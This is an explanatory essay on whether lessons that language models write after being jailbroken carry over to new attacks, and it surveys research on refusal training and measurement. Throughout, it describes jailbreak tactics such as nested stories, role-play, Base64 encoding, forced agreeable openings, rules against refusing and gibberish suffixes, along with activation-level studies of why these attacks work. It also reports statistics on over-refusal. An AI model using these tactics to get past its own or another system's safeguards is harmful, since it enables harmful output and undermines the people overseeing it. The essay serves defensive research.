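# Do the Lessons Language Models Write About Past Jailbreaks Generalize?

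## What a self-written lesson is, and the question asked of it

A self-written lesson is a short text that a language model writes after attempting a task, usually unsuccessfully, and rereads before later attempts. Language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, carry nothing over from one conversation to the next on their own, so a program has to store the lesson outside the model and put it back into the model's input. Since 2023 researchers have built stores of these lessons for agents, which are language models that act through software to write code, browse websites or run errands in simulated houses. A few groups have since applied the idea to security. After someone tricks a model into giving a harmful answer, the model writes a note about what went wrong and consults it from then on. The note may describe how the trick worked, or it may describe only what that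 particular trick looked like, in which case an attacker gets past it by changing the trick's appearance.

### Refusals, jailbreaks and how to count them

After its first training on large amounts of text, a language model has no settled habit of refusing anything, so developers train it to refuse. In the basic method, supervised fine-tuning, they pair harmful requests with polite refusals, mix these pairs into ordinary examples of good answers, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) until it imitates the examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which refusals made up only about 5 percent of the examples and the model then responded safely to about 95 percent of toxic prompts. In a second stage, reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring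 answers more likely. Companies may also filter a released model's inputs and outputs, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*.

The resulting refusals can depend on wording. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show OpenAI's o3 model responding to two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the blunter one. They explain that refusal training centres on the intent a request seems to express. For GPT-5, OpenAI switched to scoring the output instead. Each answer gets a safety score and a helpfulness score, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product, so a helpful but plainly unsafe answer gets a reward of zero. No training method has solved this problem. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*,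 Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three ways of training refusal on three open models and caution against treating current methods as a reliable defence.

A jailbreak is an input written to make a model give a harmful answer that it would otherwise refuse. Hu and Hooi (2026), in *A Self-Evolving Multi-Agent Framework Defense against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, write it as x′ = J(x), where x is the harmful request and J is whatever the attacker does to it, such as putting it in a role-play, a piece of code, a cipher or a hypothetical scenario. The two parts can vary independently, and one J applied to many requests gives an attack family. Hu and Hooi took harmful requests from a standard collection of 520 and tried them on three models. None succeeded when sent unchanged, but when the requests were wrapped in code, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, gave something other than a refusal 98 percent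 of the time.

That 98 percent is an attack success rate, the share of attack attempts that draw a harmful answer, but it is a poor measure. Hu and Hooi searched each response for stock refusal phrases and counted every response without one as a success. They also had a second model rate the responses for harmfulness from 1 to 10, counting 7 or more as a success, which gave 57 percent. For an attack built on stories within stories, the gap was wider, 78 against 14.6 percent, presumably because the model often didn't refuse but produced nothing useful. The phrase list can also undercount successes, because it includes the word "creativity", which a harmful answer might well contain.

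Judges also make mistakes, and *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) points out that their false alarms inflate the attack success rate. If a is the true rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognizes, and f the share of failed attacks that it wrongly flags, the measured rate is a·t + (1 − a)·f. With a true rate of 5 percent, t = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the measured rate is 14 percent, nearly three times the true rate. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) explains how this biases comparisons between systems when the judge errs more on one than on the other. Even with a perfect judge, researchers must choose how many attempts to allow per request and how to combine them, and *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) finds that such choices change the conclusions.

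A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so that rate has to be reported with a measure of over-refusal, which means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Researchers measure over-refusal as the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. The informative test questions are harmless ones that look harmful, such as how to "kill a process" on a computer. In *Membrane*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a harmless counterpart for each of their 320 harmful test prompts and scored models by the harmonic mean of the share of harmful prompts refused and the share of harmless prompts let through. A model that refused everything would score 0, and an undefended model that answered 91.9 percent of the harmful prompts and refused 1.6 percent of the harmless ones scored 15 out of 100.

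Ordinary safety training can cause over-refusal by teaching a model to refuse harmless content that appears alongside harmful content. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) stripped the harm from harmful requests in a training set and kept the rest, so that a request for help with faking a testimonial video might become a request for help with a video. Their model refused under 4 percent of these edited requests before safety training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still refused 96 percent when the researchers paraphrased them so loosely that much of the original content was gone. A written lesson could cause the same problem, but a person could at least find it by reading the lesson.

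### The loop

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) sets out the loop that later systems vary. An actor, a language model with instructions for the task, makes an attempt and leaves a record of everything it saw and did. An evaluator scores the record, sometimes only as pass or fail. After a fail, a language model in a third role receives the record, the verdict and any earlier notes, and writes a note of a few sentences on what went wrong and what to do instead. The program adds the note to a memory, which usually holds one to three. The actor then starts the same task over with the notes in its input, and the loop repeats until an attempt passes or the tries run out. The models' weights don't change. The agent in *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) still uses this loop, with at most three notes.

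In one of the published runs, an agent in a simulated room described in text had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It searched the drawers, then found a mug on desk 1, which also held the lamp. It carried the mug to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that was not there, so the attempt was marked as a fail. In its note, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that it would go to desk 1 next time because the lamp was there. On the second attempt, it went to desk 1, took the mug, switched on the lamp and succeeded.

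The note worked, but it is hard to tell which half of it helped. The lamp's location is only useful in that one room. The advice about order sounds more general, but the record suggests a different error, since the agent had already stood at the desk with the lamp and then walked away. The distinction would matter in another room, but it matters little in Reflexion because the agent retries the same task in the same room, where a note giving the lamp's location is enough.

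Reflexion's best-known result, from 2023, is on HumanEval, a set of Python programming problems. GPT-4 solved 80 percent of them alone and 91 percent with the Reflexion loop. That result is now dated, and the experiments in which Shinn and colleagues removed parts of the loop are more useful today. On 50 hard problems in the programming language Rust, GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent. It also solved 60 percent when it wrote and ran its own tests but skipped the written reflection. When it reflected without tests, it solved only 52 percent, because it could not tell whether a program was already right and kept editing correct ones. With both tests and reflection, it solved 68 percent. On another set of Python problems, the loop did slightly worse than GPT-4 alone, at 77 percent against 80. The self-written tests were unreliable on that set, where 16 percent of the programs that passed them were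 wrong, compared with about 1 percent on HumanEval.

The loop is therefore only as good as its verdict, and a reliable verdict is hard to get for jailbreaks. A coding agent can check its program by running it, but a model that has fallen for a jailbreak has no such check, because the exchange looks to it like an ordinary request that it answered. Hu and Hooi have the defended model rate its own finished answer for harm, and a high rating triggers a lesson, so the model has to recognize harm that it missed while answering.

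Reflexion used its notes for only one task. *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023) had an agent practise on a collection of training tasks and a model distil the attempts into a running list of insights. The agent then used that list on unseen tasks, with a single try at each. *ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) has no separate training phase. Its agent works through a stream of tasks, judges for itself whether each attempt succeeded, and writes strategy notes from both successes and failures. When the next task arrives, it looks up the most relevant notes.

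### What a lesson is not

An episode is the raw record of one attempt. In an example from Du (2026), *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, a user corrects the date format on three separate days. Each correction is an episode, and a system might distil the three into "user prefers DD/MM/YYYY". Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, distinguish a note that corrects one episode from a rule drawn from many similar ones. Both count as lessons here. Many systems keep lessons and episodes side by side. ExpeL, for example, puts its whole list of insights into the agent's input and adds the most similar successful episodes as examples. Lessons seem to contribute something that episodes lack, at least on a retry. On a set of reasoning questions, Shinn and colleagues found that a written reflection added 8 percentage points to what the model gained from rereading its last attempt.

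A model can also reflect without saving the reflection. It drafts an answer, notices that the answer is harmful, and rewrites it. This may well prevent harm in the current conversation, but the model carries nothing over to the next one. Hu and Hooi criticise earlier self-reflection defences for having to work out the same attack afresh every time.

Fine-tuning has a lasting effect because it changes the model's weights, but it requires access to them and leaves nothing that a person can read. A lesson is text that an operator can inspect, correct or delete, and it works with models that a company offers only over the internet. But it has no effect unless it reaches the model's input at the right moment.

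### Three lessons from one attack

Suppose an attacker wants instructions for breaking into a company's computer network. The model refuses the direct request. The attacker then asks for a story whose characters tell each other stories, and in the innermost one some experts talk through how they would do it. The model writes the story, working instructions included. A judge flags the answer, and the model writes a lesson. It might write any of these:

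- **Topic:** Refuse requests for help with breaking into computer networks.
- **Wrapper:** Refuse requests for nested stories in which characters explain how to do something.
- **Reason:** The instructions looked like fiction because a character was speaking, but a reader could still follow them. Judge an answer by what it would enable a reader to do, whoever speaks in it.

Each of them would have stopped the original attack. They part ways on what comes later, assuming that the model applies each one to the letter:

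| Later request | Right response | Topic lesson | Wrapper lesson | Reason lesson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested story about making a poison | Refuse | Misses it | Catches it | Catches it |
| Network break-in, disguised as a coding exercise | Refuse | Catches it, if the model sees through the disguise | Misses it | Catches it, if the model sees through the disguise |
| Making a poison, posed as a hypothetical scenario | Refuse | Misses it | Misses it | Catches it |
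| Administrator testing the company's own network | Answer | Blocks it | Lets it through | May block it |
| Nested story in which a grandmother explains how to bake bread | Answer | Lets it through | Blocks it | Lets it through |
| Parent asking which cleaning products are dangerous to mix | Answer | Lets it through | Lets it through | May block it |

The lesson that states the reason does best against the attacks, but it is also the vaguest. This vagueness is a problem for the parent's question, because the answer would enable a reader to do harm, yet refusing to give it would be silly. Someone would have to add a scope, the conditions under which the lesson applies. Topic, wrapper and reason are only three of the levels at which one can describe an attack.

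Psychologists call it near transfer when people apply what they learned to a case that looks like the original, and far transfer when the new case shares only the original's structure. The nested story about poison is an example of near transfer, because anyone who saw the first attack would recognize the second despite the change of topic. The hypothetical scenario is an example of far transfer. It changes both the topic and the story format, and keeps only the tactic of presenting harmful instructions as something other than instructions. The coding exercise falls in between, because it keeps the topic but changes the format.

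Existing defences decide for the model how general a lesson should be. Hu and Hooi instruct it to describe the method of the attack and leave out the topic. One lesson written this way, after a nested role-play attack, is to refuse when a request uses nested personas "to elicit harmful operational instructions". The word "harmful" keeps the lesson from blocking harmless requests, like the one about the grandmother and her bread, but it also requires the model to judge what is harmful, which the attack had led it to get wrong. In the defence by Choi and colleagues, each memory entry instead specifies when to block a request and which similar-looking requests to permit.

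### Where generalization can fail

Du describes agent memory as a cycle of writing, managing and reading. Reading includes both finding a lesson and following it, which are useful to separate for jailbreaks. A lesson can therefore fail to generalize at any of four steps, when it is written, managed, found or followed.

The model has to write the right content into the lesson. This is hard after a single attack, because a lesson about the topic, the wrapper or the reason would fit the evidence equally well. The model can also write something false. *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that sees a few timeouts, notes that a service has failed and then avoids it, so it never discovers that the note is wrong.

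Memory programs summarize, merge and delete stored lessons to save space. Du gives the example of an instruction never to call a company's live database directly, which may still be there after the first round of summarizing but be gone by the third. In a lesson about a jailbreak, the sentence explaining why the attack worked is longer than the name of the wrapper, so it would be an obvious one to cut.

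*Retrieving.* Once the store is too large to show in full, the system has to choose which lessons to show the model. ReasoningBank, like many systems, picks the items whose text most resembles the task, but Du warns that the most similar record need not be the most useful. A lesson about characters in nested stories may share few words with a hypothetical question about poison, so a good lesson can go unretrieved while the attack succeeds. Reflexion doesn't have this problem because it can show all three of its notes.

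A model may have the right lesson in its input and still comply with the attacker. In one experiment, Hu and Hooi removed the component that turns retrieved rules into a binding decision but left the rules in the input as reminders, and the attack success rate rose substantially.

A lesson stops an attack only if all four steps succeed, so their probabilities multiply. If each step succeeds nine times in ten, given that the earlier ones did, the lesson stops 0.9⁴, or about 66 percent, of the attacks it should stop. An attack success rate reflects only this combined result. When a defence fails against an unfamiliar wrapper, the rate alone doesn't show whether the lesson was poor or the program never retrieved a good one, and the two faults need different repairs.

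## The surface and the structure of a jailbreak

A lesson can capture how a jailbreak works only if the attack has some structure beneath its appearance. A surface feature is anything the attacker could change without changing why the attack works. The attack's deep structure is whatever explains why it works. These definitions leave open which level of explanation to use. A casual reader might describe the nested story about a network break-in as fiction, while a security researcher might describe it as a way of passing instructions off as fiction. Someone measuring signals inside the model might notice only that one of them has dropped.

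### Five levels of description

All five of these descriptions fit the nested-story attack:

| Level | In the nested-story attack | A later attack that keeps this and changes everything above it |
|---|---|---|
| Topic | Breaking into a computer network | Any other request about breaking into a network |
| Wording | The exact sentences that set up the story | The same text with a request about poison pasted in |
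| Wrapper | A story within a story | A newly written nested story about poison, with other characters |
| Tactic | Presenting instructions as something other than instructions | A hypothetical scenario about poison |
| Weakness | The model puts following the user's directions ahead of avoiding harm | A request about poison, with rules of style that leave no room for a refusal |

At deeper levels of description, more of a jailbreak's features count as surface. Two nested stories with different wording have the same structure at the level of the wrapper, but at the level of the tactic the nested story is itself a surface detail that a hypothetical scenario could replace. A lesson therefore has to be judged against a particular range of later attacks, and saying that it "captured the structure" means little without specifying the level.

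The lesson about judging an answer by what it would enable a reader to do is at the level of the tactic. A lesson at the bottom level would be even vaguer. It would be not to put the user's directions ahead of avoiding harm, which is roughly what safety training was already meant to teach the model.

Some attacks don't have all five levels. In one well-known kind, a computer search finds a string of apparently random characters that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request. The attack has a topic and wording that a person can describe, but no story or disguise to recognize. A model's lesson about such an attack could contain little more than the fact that the request ended in gibberish.

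### Two weaknesses that safety training leaves behind

The idea of a deepest level goes back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed that jailbreaks exploit two weaknesses. One is called competing objectives. Developers train a chatbot to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and avoid harm, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict. For instance, the attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. Training has rewarded the model for following harmless formatting instructions like this one, and a refusal would be an odd way to continue after that phrase.

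Wei and colleagues tested this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests from OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety testing. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 7 of them when asked to start with the agreeable opening, and to 2 when asked to start with a plain greeting. Another attack, which used a list of rules forbidding the usual phrases of refusal, worked on 8 requests, and a version with the rules reversed worked on none. The numbers are small, but the comparisons are good tests of the explanation because the two prompts in each pair look almost the same and differ in the part that should matter if the explanation is right.

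The other weakness is mismatched generalization. A model learns from much more varied text than its safety training covers, so it may understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. Wei and colleagues wrote the requests in Base64, a standard code that turns text into letters and digits, and asked for the answers in the same code. GPT-4 gave a harmful answer to 11 of the 32. The weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo did so only once, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the code. A more capable model can be easier to attack this way, and Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger will not fix either weakness.

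The two weaknesses call for different lessons. A model that complied because of a formatting instruction needs to learn which instruction should take priority. A model that answered an encoded request needs to learn to decode the request and then judge it as if it had arrived in plain English. Neither lesson would help much with the other kind of attack, so there may be more than one structure to learn, even at the deepest level.

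But it isn't always clear which weakness an attack exploits. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which sets out to refine the two categories, classifies a harmful request disguised as an innocent educational question under competing objectives. It could equally be mismatched generalization, since safety training may have contained too few disguises of this kind. The nested story is ambiguous in the same way. Wei and colleagues could see only the inputs and outputs of the companies' models, and they describe their own confirmation as indirect. A model writing a lesson about an attack that has just succeeded against it is no better placed to identify the weakness.

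Attackers can also exploit both weaknesses at once. The strongest attack in *Jailbroken* combined the agreeable opening, the rules against refusing and the encoding with demands about style and format. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 30 of the 32 requests under this attack, but to no more than 12 when any one of these techniques was used alone.

### Whether new attacks reuse old tactics

If most new attacks combine familiar tactics in new ways, lessons about tactics should stay useful when the wrappers change. To identify the tactics people use, *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) took nearly 17,000 jailbreak prompts from two large public collections of ordinary users' conversations with chatbots. Researchers read about 200 of the prompts and defined 35 tactics by hand. GPT-4 then separated the harmful request in every prompt from its wrapper and listed the tactics in the wrapper, defining any new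 ones it found. The tactics included opening with a content warning and hiding the harm in a joke, and the average prompt contained about six.

GPT-4 listed 105,438 tactics, and 5,688 remained after the researchers merged those with similar definitions. This figure depends on how similar two definitions had to be to count as one, so it is a poor guide to the true number of tactics. The overlap between the two collections is more informative. One yielded 2,526 distinct tactics and the other 3,903, which, given the combined total of 5,688, suggests that they share only about 740. Common tactics presumably recur in both collections, while each also has many rare ones. A defender who had learned every tactic in the smaller collection would still meet many unfamiliar ones in the larger, at least when tactics are defined this narrowly.

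*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas et al., 2026) describes tactics more coarsely and reaches a more hopeful conclusion. Dabas and colleagues used an automated process to extract 16,901 tactics from 32 papers on attacks. They then compressed these into about 397 building blocks, aiming for a small set that could reproduce every tactic by combining only a few blocks at a time, and used language models to describe each block in words. They also tested whether combinations of blocks from earlier attacks could account for the tactics in attacks published after 15 August 2024. About five to seven blocks were enough for each new tactic.

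This result is less impressive if a loose resemblance counts as an explanation. There are about 5 trillion ways to choose six items from 397, so some combination will resemble almost any new tactic. The training experiment in the same paper is stronger evidence. Dabas and colleagues trained a model on many different combinations of the basic tactics instead of on whole attacks. The model became substantially more robust to attacks that were not in its training data, including some multi-turn attacks, and over-refusal stayed low.

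That is evidence for structure at the level of tactics, but it comes from training on many combinations, whereas a lesson usually describes one attack. The parts of an attack also interact. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, split role-play wrappers into a persona, a scenario and a closing set of instructions, and tested all eight ways of including or omitting them. A part that had little effect alone could matter much more when the others were present. A model cannot determine from a single attack of this kind whether the persona, for example, would have mattered without the other parts.

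### What attacks have in common inside the model

Other researchers have looked for shared structure in the network itself. As a model reads a request, each of its layers turns every token (a word or piece of a word) into a long list of numbers, called an activation. One can average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and subtract:

r = (average activation on harmful requests) − (average activation on harmless requests)

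The result r is a direction in activation space. Moving the model's activations along r makes them more like its activations when it reads something harmful. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) calls this direction the refusal feature, because earlier work had found that removing it stops a model from refusing.

Yu and colleagues applied four attack methods to 400 harmful requests on three open models. The methods look nothing alike. One adds a string of gibberish, one has a second language model rewrite the request until it works, one evolves prompts by a process modelled on natural selection, and one uses templates written by people. For each method, they measured how the successful attacks shifted the model's activations compared with the same requests sent plainly. All four shifts pointed roughly opposite to r. They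 then reran the successful attacks while holding only the refusal feature at the value it had without the attack, and nearly all of the attacks failed.

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied more kinds of attack in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*. For each kind, they averaged the difference between a model's activations on the same request with and without the jailbreak, which gave a "jailbreak vector". They then took successful attacks of every kind and subtracted a single kind's vector while the model answered. On four models with weaker safeguards, at most 14 percent of the attacks still worked, and with many of the vectors none did. When they subtracted a random vector of the same size, 57 to 71 percent still worked. Even the gibberish attack and a role-play attack could each be stopped with the other's vector.

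Ball and colleagues suggest that effective jailbreaks lower the model's perception of harm. To test this, they removed the harmfulness direction from each jailbreak vector and subtracted what was left. On Vicuna 13B, an open model from 2023, 48 percent of the attacks then got through, compared with 2 percent when the full vectors were subtracted. On MPT 7B, removing the direction made almost no difference. The attacks that lowered perceived harm the most were also not the ones that worked most often. Ball and colleagues conclude that lowering perceived harm is the main shared mechanism in most of these models, though not the only one.

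The subtraction experiment is weaker evidence for a common mechanism than it looks. Subtracting a vector that suppresses a model's harm signal amounts to adding that signal, and Ball and colleagues found that adding it makes a model refuse harmless questions. A strong enough push towards refusal should stop an attack however the attack works. The jailbreak vectors' similar directions are better evidence. Their average similarity was between 0.49 and 0.66, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated, and it fell only a little when the researchers removed the harmfulness component. The attacks therefore have something else in common, which may only be that they put extra instructions around the request. The controls don't rule this out, because they were a vector for translating requests into Italian and an unrelated vector for happiness.

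Both papers also reveal less about mismatched generalization than about competing objectives. Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and a similar cipher, the attacks for which it is most doubtful that the model recognizes the request as harmful. Yu and colleagues used their finding to train models to refuse harmful requests while the refusal feature was switched off, so that refusal would depend on more than one signal. On Mistral-7B, the success rate of the human-written templates fell from 73 to 6.5 percent and that of the rewriting attack from 70 to 22 percent. Ordinary refusal training on the same data reduced them only to 15 and 43 percent. The attacks that still worked on another of their trained models often made it answer in a language other than English or in a dialect that was rare in the training data, which looks like mismatched generalization.

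### Evidence that attacks work in different ways

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reach the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests, making 10,800 attempts including the plain requests, and recorded which ones succeeded on five open models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read the model's activation at the last token of the prompt and predict whether the attack will succeed. Some probes were linear, and others could learn nonlinear patterns. When the test set contained the same attack methods as the training set, the probes were right more than 80 percent of the time on three models and at least 70 percent on the other two, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

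To test transfer, Kirch and colleagues trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and evaluated them on the tenth, leaving out each method in turn. Average accuracy was typically below 70 percent. Few probes exceeded 80 percent, and many did worse than guessing. Nonlinear probes also transferred poorly. Transfer was consistently better only on a Mistral model without explicit safety training. Kirch and colleagues infer that different methods exploit different features of the prompt, and that no simple universal signal marks a successful jailbreak.

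Large differences in how often attack methods succeed may explain at least part of this. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the median method worked 10 percent of the time and the best one more than 60 percent. A probe could therefore do well by recognizing the method and predicting its usual result, without picking up anything about why attacks succeed. Such a probe would fail on a new method. In an earlier version of their paper, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) found that activations cluster by type of attack, so the activations contain the information a probe would need for this shortcut. If the probes took this shortcut, they learned surface features because those were enough to fit the training set, which is also the worry about written lessons. Kirch and colleagues acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes failed to detect.

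These results can all be true, even of a single model, though they appear to conflict. Kirch and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both tested Gemma-7B and looked at the end of the prompt, but they made different comparisons. Yu and colleagues compared successful attacks with the plain request and found that they all lower the refusal feature on average. Kirch and colleagues compared successful attacks with failed ones. A drop in the refusal feature would predict success for an unfamiliar method only if the size of the drop determined the outcome, and Ball and colleagues found no clear relation between the two. Attacks most likely affect the model by different routes that converge late, on the signal that leads to refusal. The routes correspond to the wrapper and the tactic, but the point where they converge is inside the model and doesn't correspond to anything in the prompt's text.

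A written lesson can describe how a particular jailbreak works. It can't do much about the low refusal-feature activation that different jailbreaks have in common, because telling a model that the activation was too low gives it nothing to act on. A general reminder to watch for harm might raise it, though, whichever attack is under way. This makes it harder to interpret an experiment in which a lesson works against an unfamiliar attack, since the lesson may have helped by describing the attack well or simply by mentioning harm.

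### A harmless request in the same wrapper

A harder test of the distinction between surface and structure is to keep an attack's wrapper and remove the harm. The grandmother's nested story about baking bread has the same wrapper as the break-in attack and arguably the same tactic, since it also presents instructions as fiction. A model that refuses the bread story has learned only what the attack looked like.

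Wei and colleagues ran a small version of this test by putting a harmless riddle, whose answer is "unicorn", into each of their attacks, four of which were popular role-plays. GPT-4 solved the riddle in all four role-plays, but in three of them it also gave harmful answers to at least half of the harmful requests. Anthropic's Claude v1.3 was almost immune to the role-plays, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that its developers had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also failed to solve the riddle in two of the four. This is weak evidence because they asked only one riddle, once per role-play, but it is consistent with Claude having partly learned to refuse the format. The training did not protect Claude from other kinds of attack, and at least one attack succeeded for each of the 32 harmful requests.

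*WildTeaming at Scale* offers a much larger test. The researchers built four sets of training examples: direct harmful requests, direct harmless ones that sound harmful, harmful requests wrapped in tactics from the user chats, and harmless requests wrapped in the same way. They then trained versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on different selections and tested each on new examples. The figures are percentages:

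| Safety examples in training | Wrapped attacks that succeeded | Harmless wrapped requests refused | Direct harmful requests answered | Attacks from a separate set of templates that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrapped harmful only | 1.0 | 54.8 | 32.1 | 44.3 |
| Wrapped harmful and harmless | 2.5 | 2.8 | 20.8 | 16.0 |
| Direct harmful and harmless | 57.5 | 1.2 | 1.9 | 43.7 |
| Direct and wrapped, harmful only | 0.2 | 54.4 | 5.7 | 36.7 |
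| All four sets | 1.7 | 1.6 | 3.1 | 14.0 |

The model trained only on wrapped harmful requests had a very low attack success rate, but it refused more than half of the harmless requests in similar wrappers and answered almost a third of the harmful requests that had no wrapper. It had apparently learned to treat the wrapper as the sign of danger. The model trained only on direct requests nearly always recognized harm in plain language but missed it more than half of the time when the request was wrapped.

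The last column is the most interesting because its attacks came from another source. Adding harmless wrapped requests to the harmful ones in training cut these attacks' success rate from 44 to 16 percent. The model also became much less inclined to refuse, so a general increase in caution can't explain the drop. The harmless examples made the wrapper useless as a clue, so the model had to rely on the request. Part of the gain may come from having more training examples, since leaving out a set presumably reduced their number. The finding comes from changing a model's weights, and a written lesson may not work the same way. Still, the result gives some support to memory entries like those of Choi and colleagues, which specify the similar-looking requests to permit along with the ones to block.

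Text added to a model's input can cause over-refusal too. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two such defences for diffusion language models, which fill in an answer over several passes instead of writing it word by word. One adds a reminder to behave responsibly, and the other adds text that a computer search has optimized against attacks. With either defence, the models refused fewer than 1 percent of ordinary science, mathematics and programming questions. Without a defence, they refused 12 percent of harmless questions that sound dangerous, and the two defences raised that rate by 8 and 16 percentage points. Those questions resemble attacks in topic and wording rather than in wrapper, so harmless requests in an attack's wrapper need a separate test, especially for systems that store rules about wrappers.

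A model can separate the two kinds of request only if it still registers the difference once both are inside the wrapper. Chowdhury and colleagues checked this directly. They wrote a harmless twin for each harmful request, with the same topic and form, put both twins into the same role-play, and compared the model's activations. Let r be the average difference between harmful and harmless twins when they arrive plainly, and δ the same difference when both are wrapped. The measure is

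ρ = (δ · r) / ‖r‖²

which is close to 1 if the wrapped difference is as strong as the plain one along the same direction, and close to 0 if it has vanished. In successful attacks, the difference stayed strong at the words of the request itself. It weakened at the tokens that mark the start of the model's answer. When the researchers reversed selected internal changes there, the model refused again. *HARC* (2026) similarly finds that models represent harmfulness and refusal separately in some layers, so that an attack could suppress refusal while the harm signal is still present.

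This suggests a correction to the idea that jailbreaks suppress the perception of harm. Ball and colleagues took their main measurements at the end of the instruction, close to where refusal is determined. When they averaged over the whole prompt instead, the drop in perceived harm was smaller in most models. In role-play attacks, at least, the model seems to detect that the request is harmful but doesn't refuse. A lesson against such an attack would therefore only have to teach the model to consider the request apart from the story before it starts to answer. The same lesson wouldn't help with an encoded request that the model never detects as harmful.

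## Noticing that an old case applies

A lesson about looking past the story to the request is useful only if the model recognizes that the lesson covers a later request. Psychologists have studied this kind of recognition in people for decades. In their experiments, people who know a solution, and can apply it when told to, often don't notice that it fits a new problem.

### The general and the tumour

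The classic experiments, in Gick and Holyoak (1980), *Analogical Problem Solving*, used a puzzle from the psychologist Karl Duncker. A patient has a stomach tumour that surgeons can't remove. Rays strong enough to destroy the tumour would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path, and weaker rays would affect neither. How can a doctor destroy the tumour and spare the tissue? A good answer is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions at once, so that they add up only where they meet. Only 2 of Duncker's 42 participants thought of this, and both needed prompting.

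Before giving students the puzzle, Gick and Holyoak had them read a story about a general who wants to capture a dictator's fortress. Many roads lead to it, but the dictator has mined them all so that small groups can pass safely while a large force would set off the mines. The general needs his whole army to take the fortress, so he divides it into small groups and sends each down a different road so that they all arrive together. The army corresponds to the rays in the puzzle, and the fortress to the tumour.

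In the first experiment, the students worked on the puzzle aloud and were told to use the story as a hint. All ten who had read it found the solution with the rays, three of them after the experimenter sent them back to the story. None of the ten students without a story found it. The second experiment used printed booklets so that an experimenter couldn't steer the students, and 76 percent solved the puzzle with the story, compared with 8 percent without it. Another group read about a general who splits up his army in the same way to put on a parade for the whole country to see. This story has the same solution but a different problem, because the general has nothing to overpower, and 49 percent of its readers solved the puzzle.

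Gick and Holyoak also tried leaving out the story's ending and asking students to solve the general's problem themselves. Of the 45 students, 22 thought of dividing the army, and 9 of those 22 (41 percent) then solved the tumour puzzle, compared with 76 percent of students who had read the finished story. The students had proposed about three solutions each for the general, so the useful one was mixed in with others. A model that writes its own lessons is in a similar position, because its note may list the real cause of a failure alongside guesses.

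In the earlier experiments, all the students knew that the first problem was supposed to help with the second. In the fourth, 27 students memorized three stories, including the one about the general, believing this was a test of recall. After a short break they got the tumour puzzle. Gick and Holyoak told 12 of them that one of the stories might contain a hint, and 11 (92 percent) solved the puzzle. Of the 15 who weren't told this, 3 (20 percent) solved it, and two of those three said they hadn't considered using the stories. Both groups had remembered the general's story equally well, so the second group did worse because they didn't think to apply it.

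The last experiment made noticing easier by dropping the two irrelevant stories. Seventeen students memorized the general's story and then tried the puzzle. Another 20 worked on the puzzle for ten minutes, memorized the story, and went back to the puzzle. Without a hint, 41 percent of the first group and 35 percent of the second solved it after reading the story. With the hint, another 35 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second solved it. In total, 26 students solved the puzzle after reading the story, and 12 of them needed the hint.

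Being able to use an old case is therefore separate from noticing that it applies. Poor memory can't fully explain the failures to notice, because some of these students read the story partway through the puzzle and still didn't connect the two. Gick and Holyoak suggest that memorizing the story may have led people to store it in too much detail, as a story about soldiers and roads, and that the hint made them describe it to themselves more abstractly. If that is right, how someone writes down a case affects whether they will later recognize a similar one.

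### What brings an old case to mind

People sometimes make the connection unaided. In *Surface and structural similarity in analogical transfer*, Holyoak and Koh (1987) recruited psychology students whose textbook explained the tumour puzzle. Three to seven days after discussing it in class, the students were given a problem in a laboratory about an expensive light bulb with a broken filament. A strong laser could mend the filament but would shatter the glass, and a weak one would do neither. Of these 21 students, 81 percent suggested aiming several weak lasers from different directions, compared with 10 percent of students who had used other textbooks. No one had told them that the course was relevant. Holyoak and Koh attribute the result to a laser being much more like an X-ray than an army is.

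They then varied surface and structure separately in four versions of a story about the light bulb. The surface feature was the instrument, either a laser or ultrasound. The structural feature was the reason for using several beams. In two versions, a strong beam would break the glass, just as strong rays would destroy healthy tissue. In the other two, no available machine was strong enough on its own, so the beams didn't need to come from different directions. Sixty-two students read one version each, did unrelated reasoning problems, and then tried the tumour puzzle, first without a hint and then with one.

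| Story about the light bulb | Solved before the hint | Solved in total, including after the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Laser, glass would break | 69% | 75% |
| Ultrasound, glass would break | 38% | 81% |
| Laser, machines too weak | 33% | 60% |
| Ultrasound, machines too weak | 13% | 47% |

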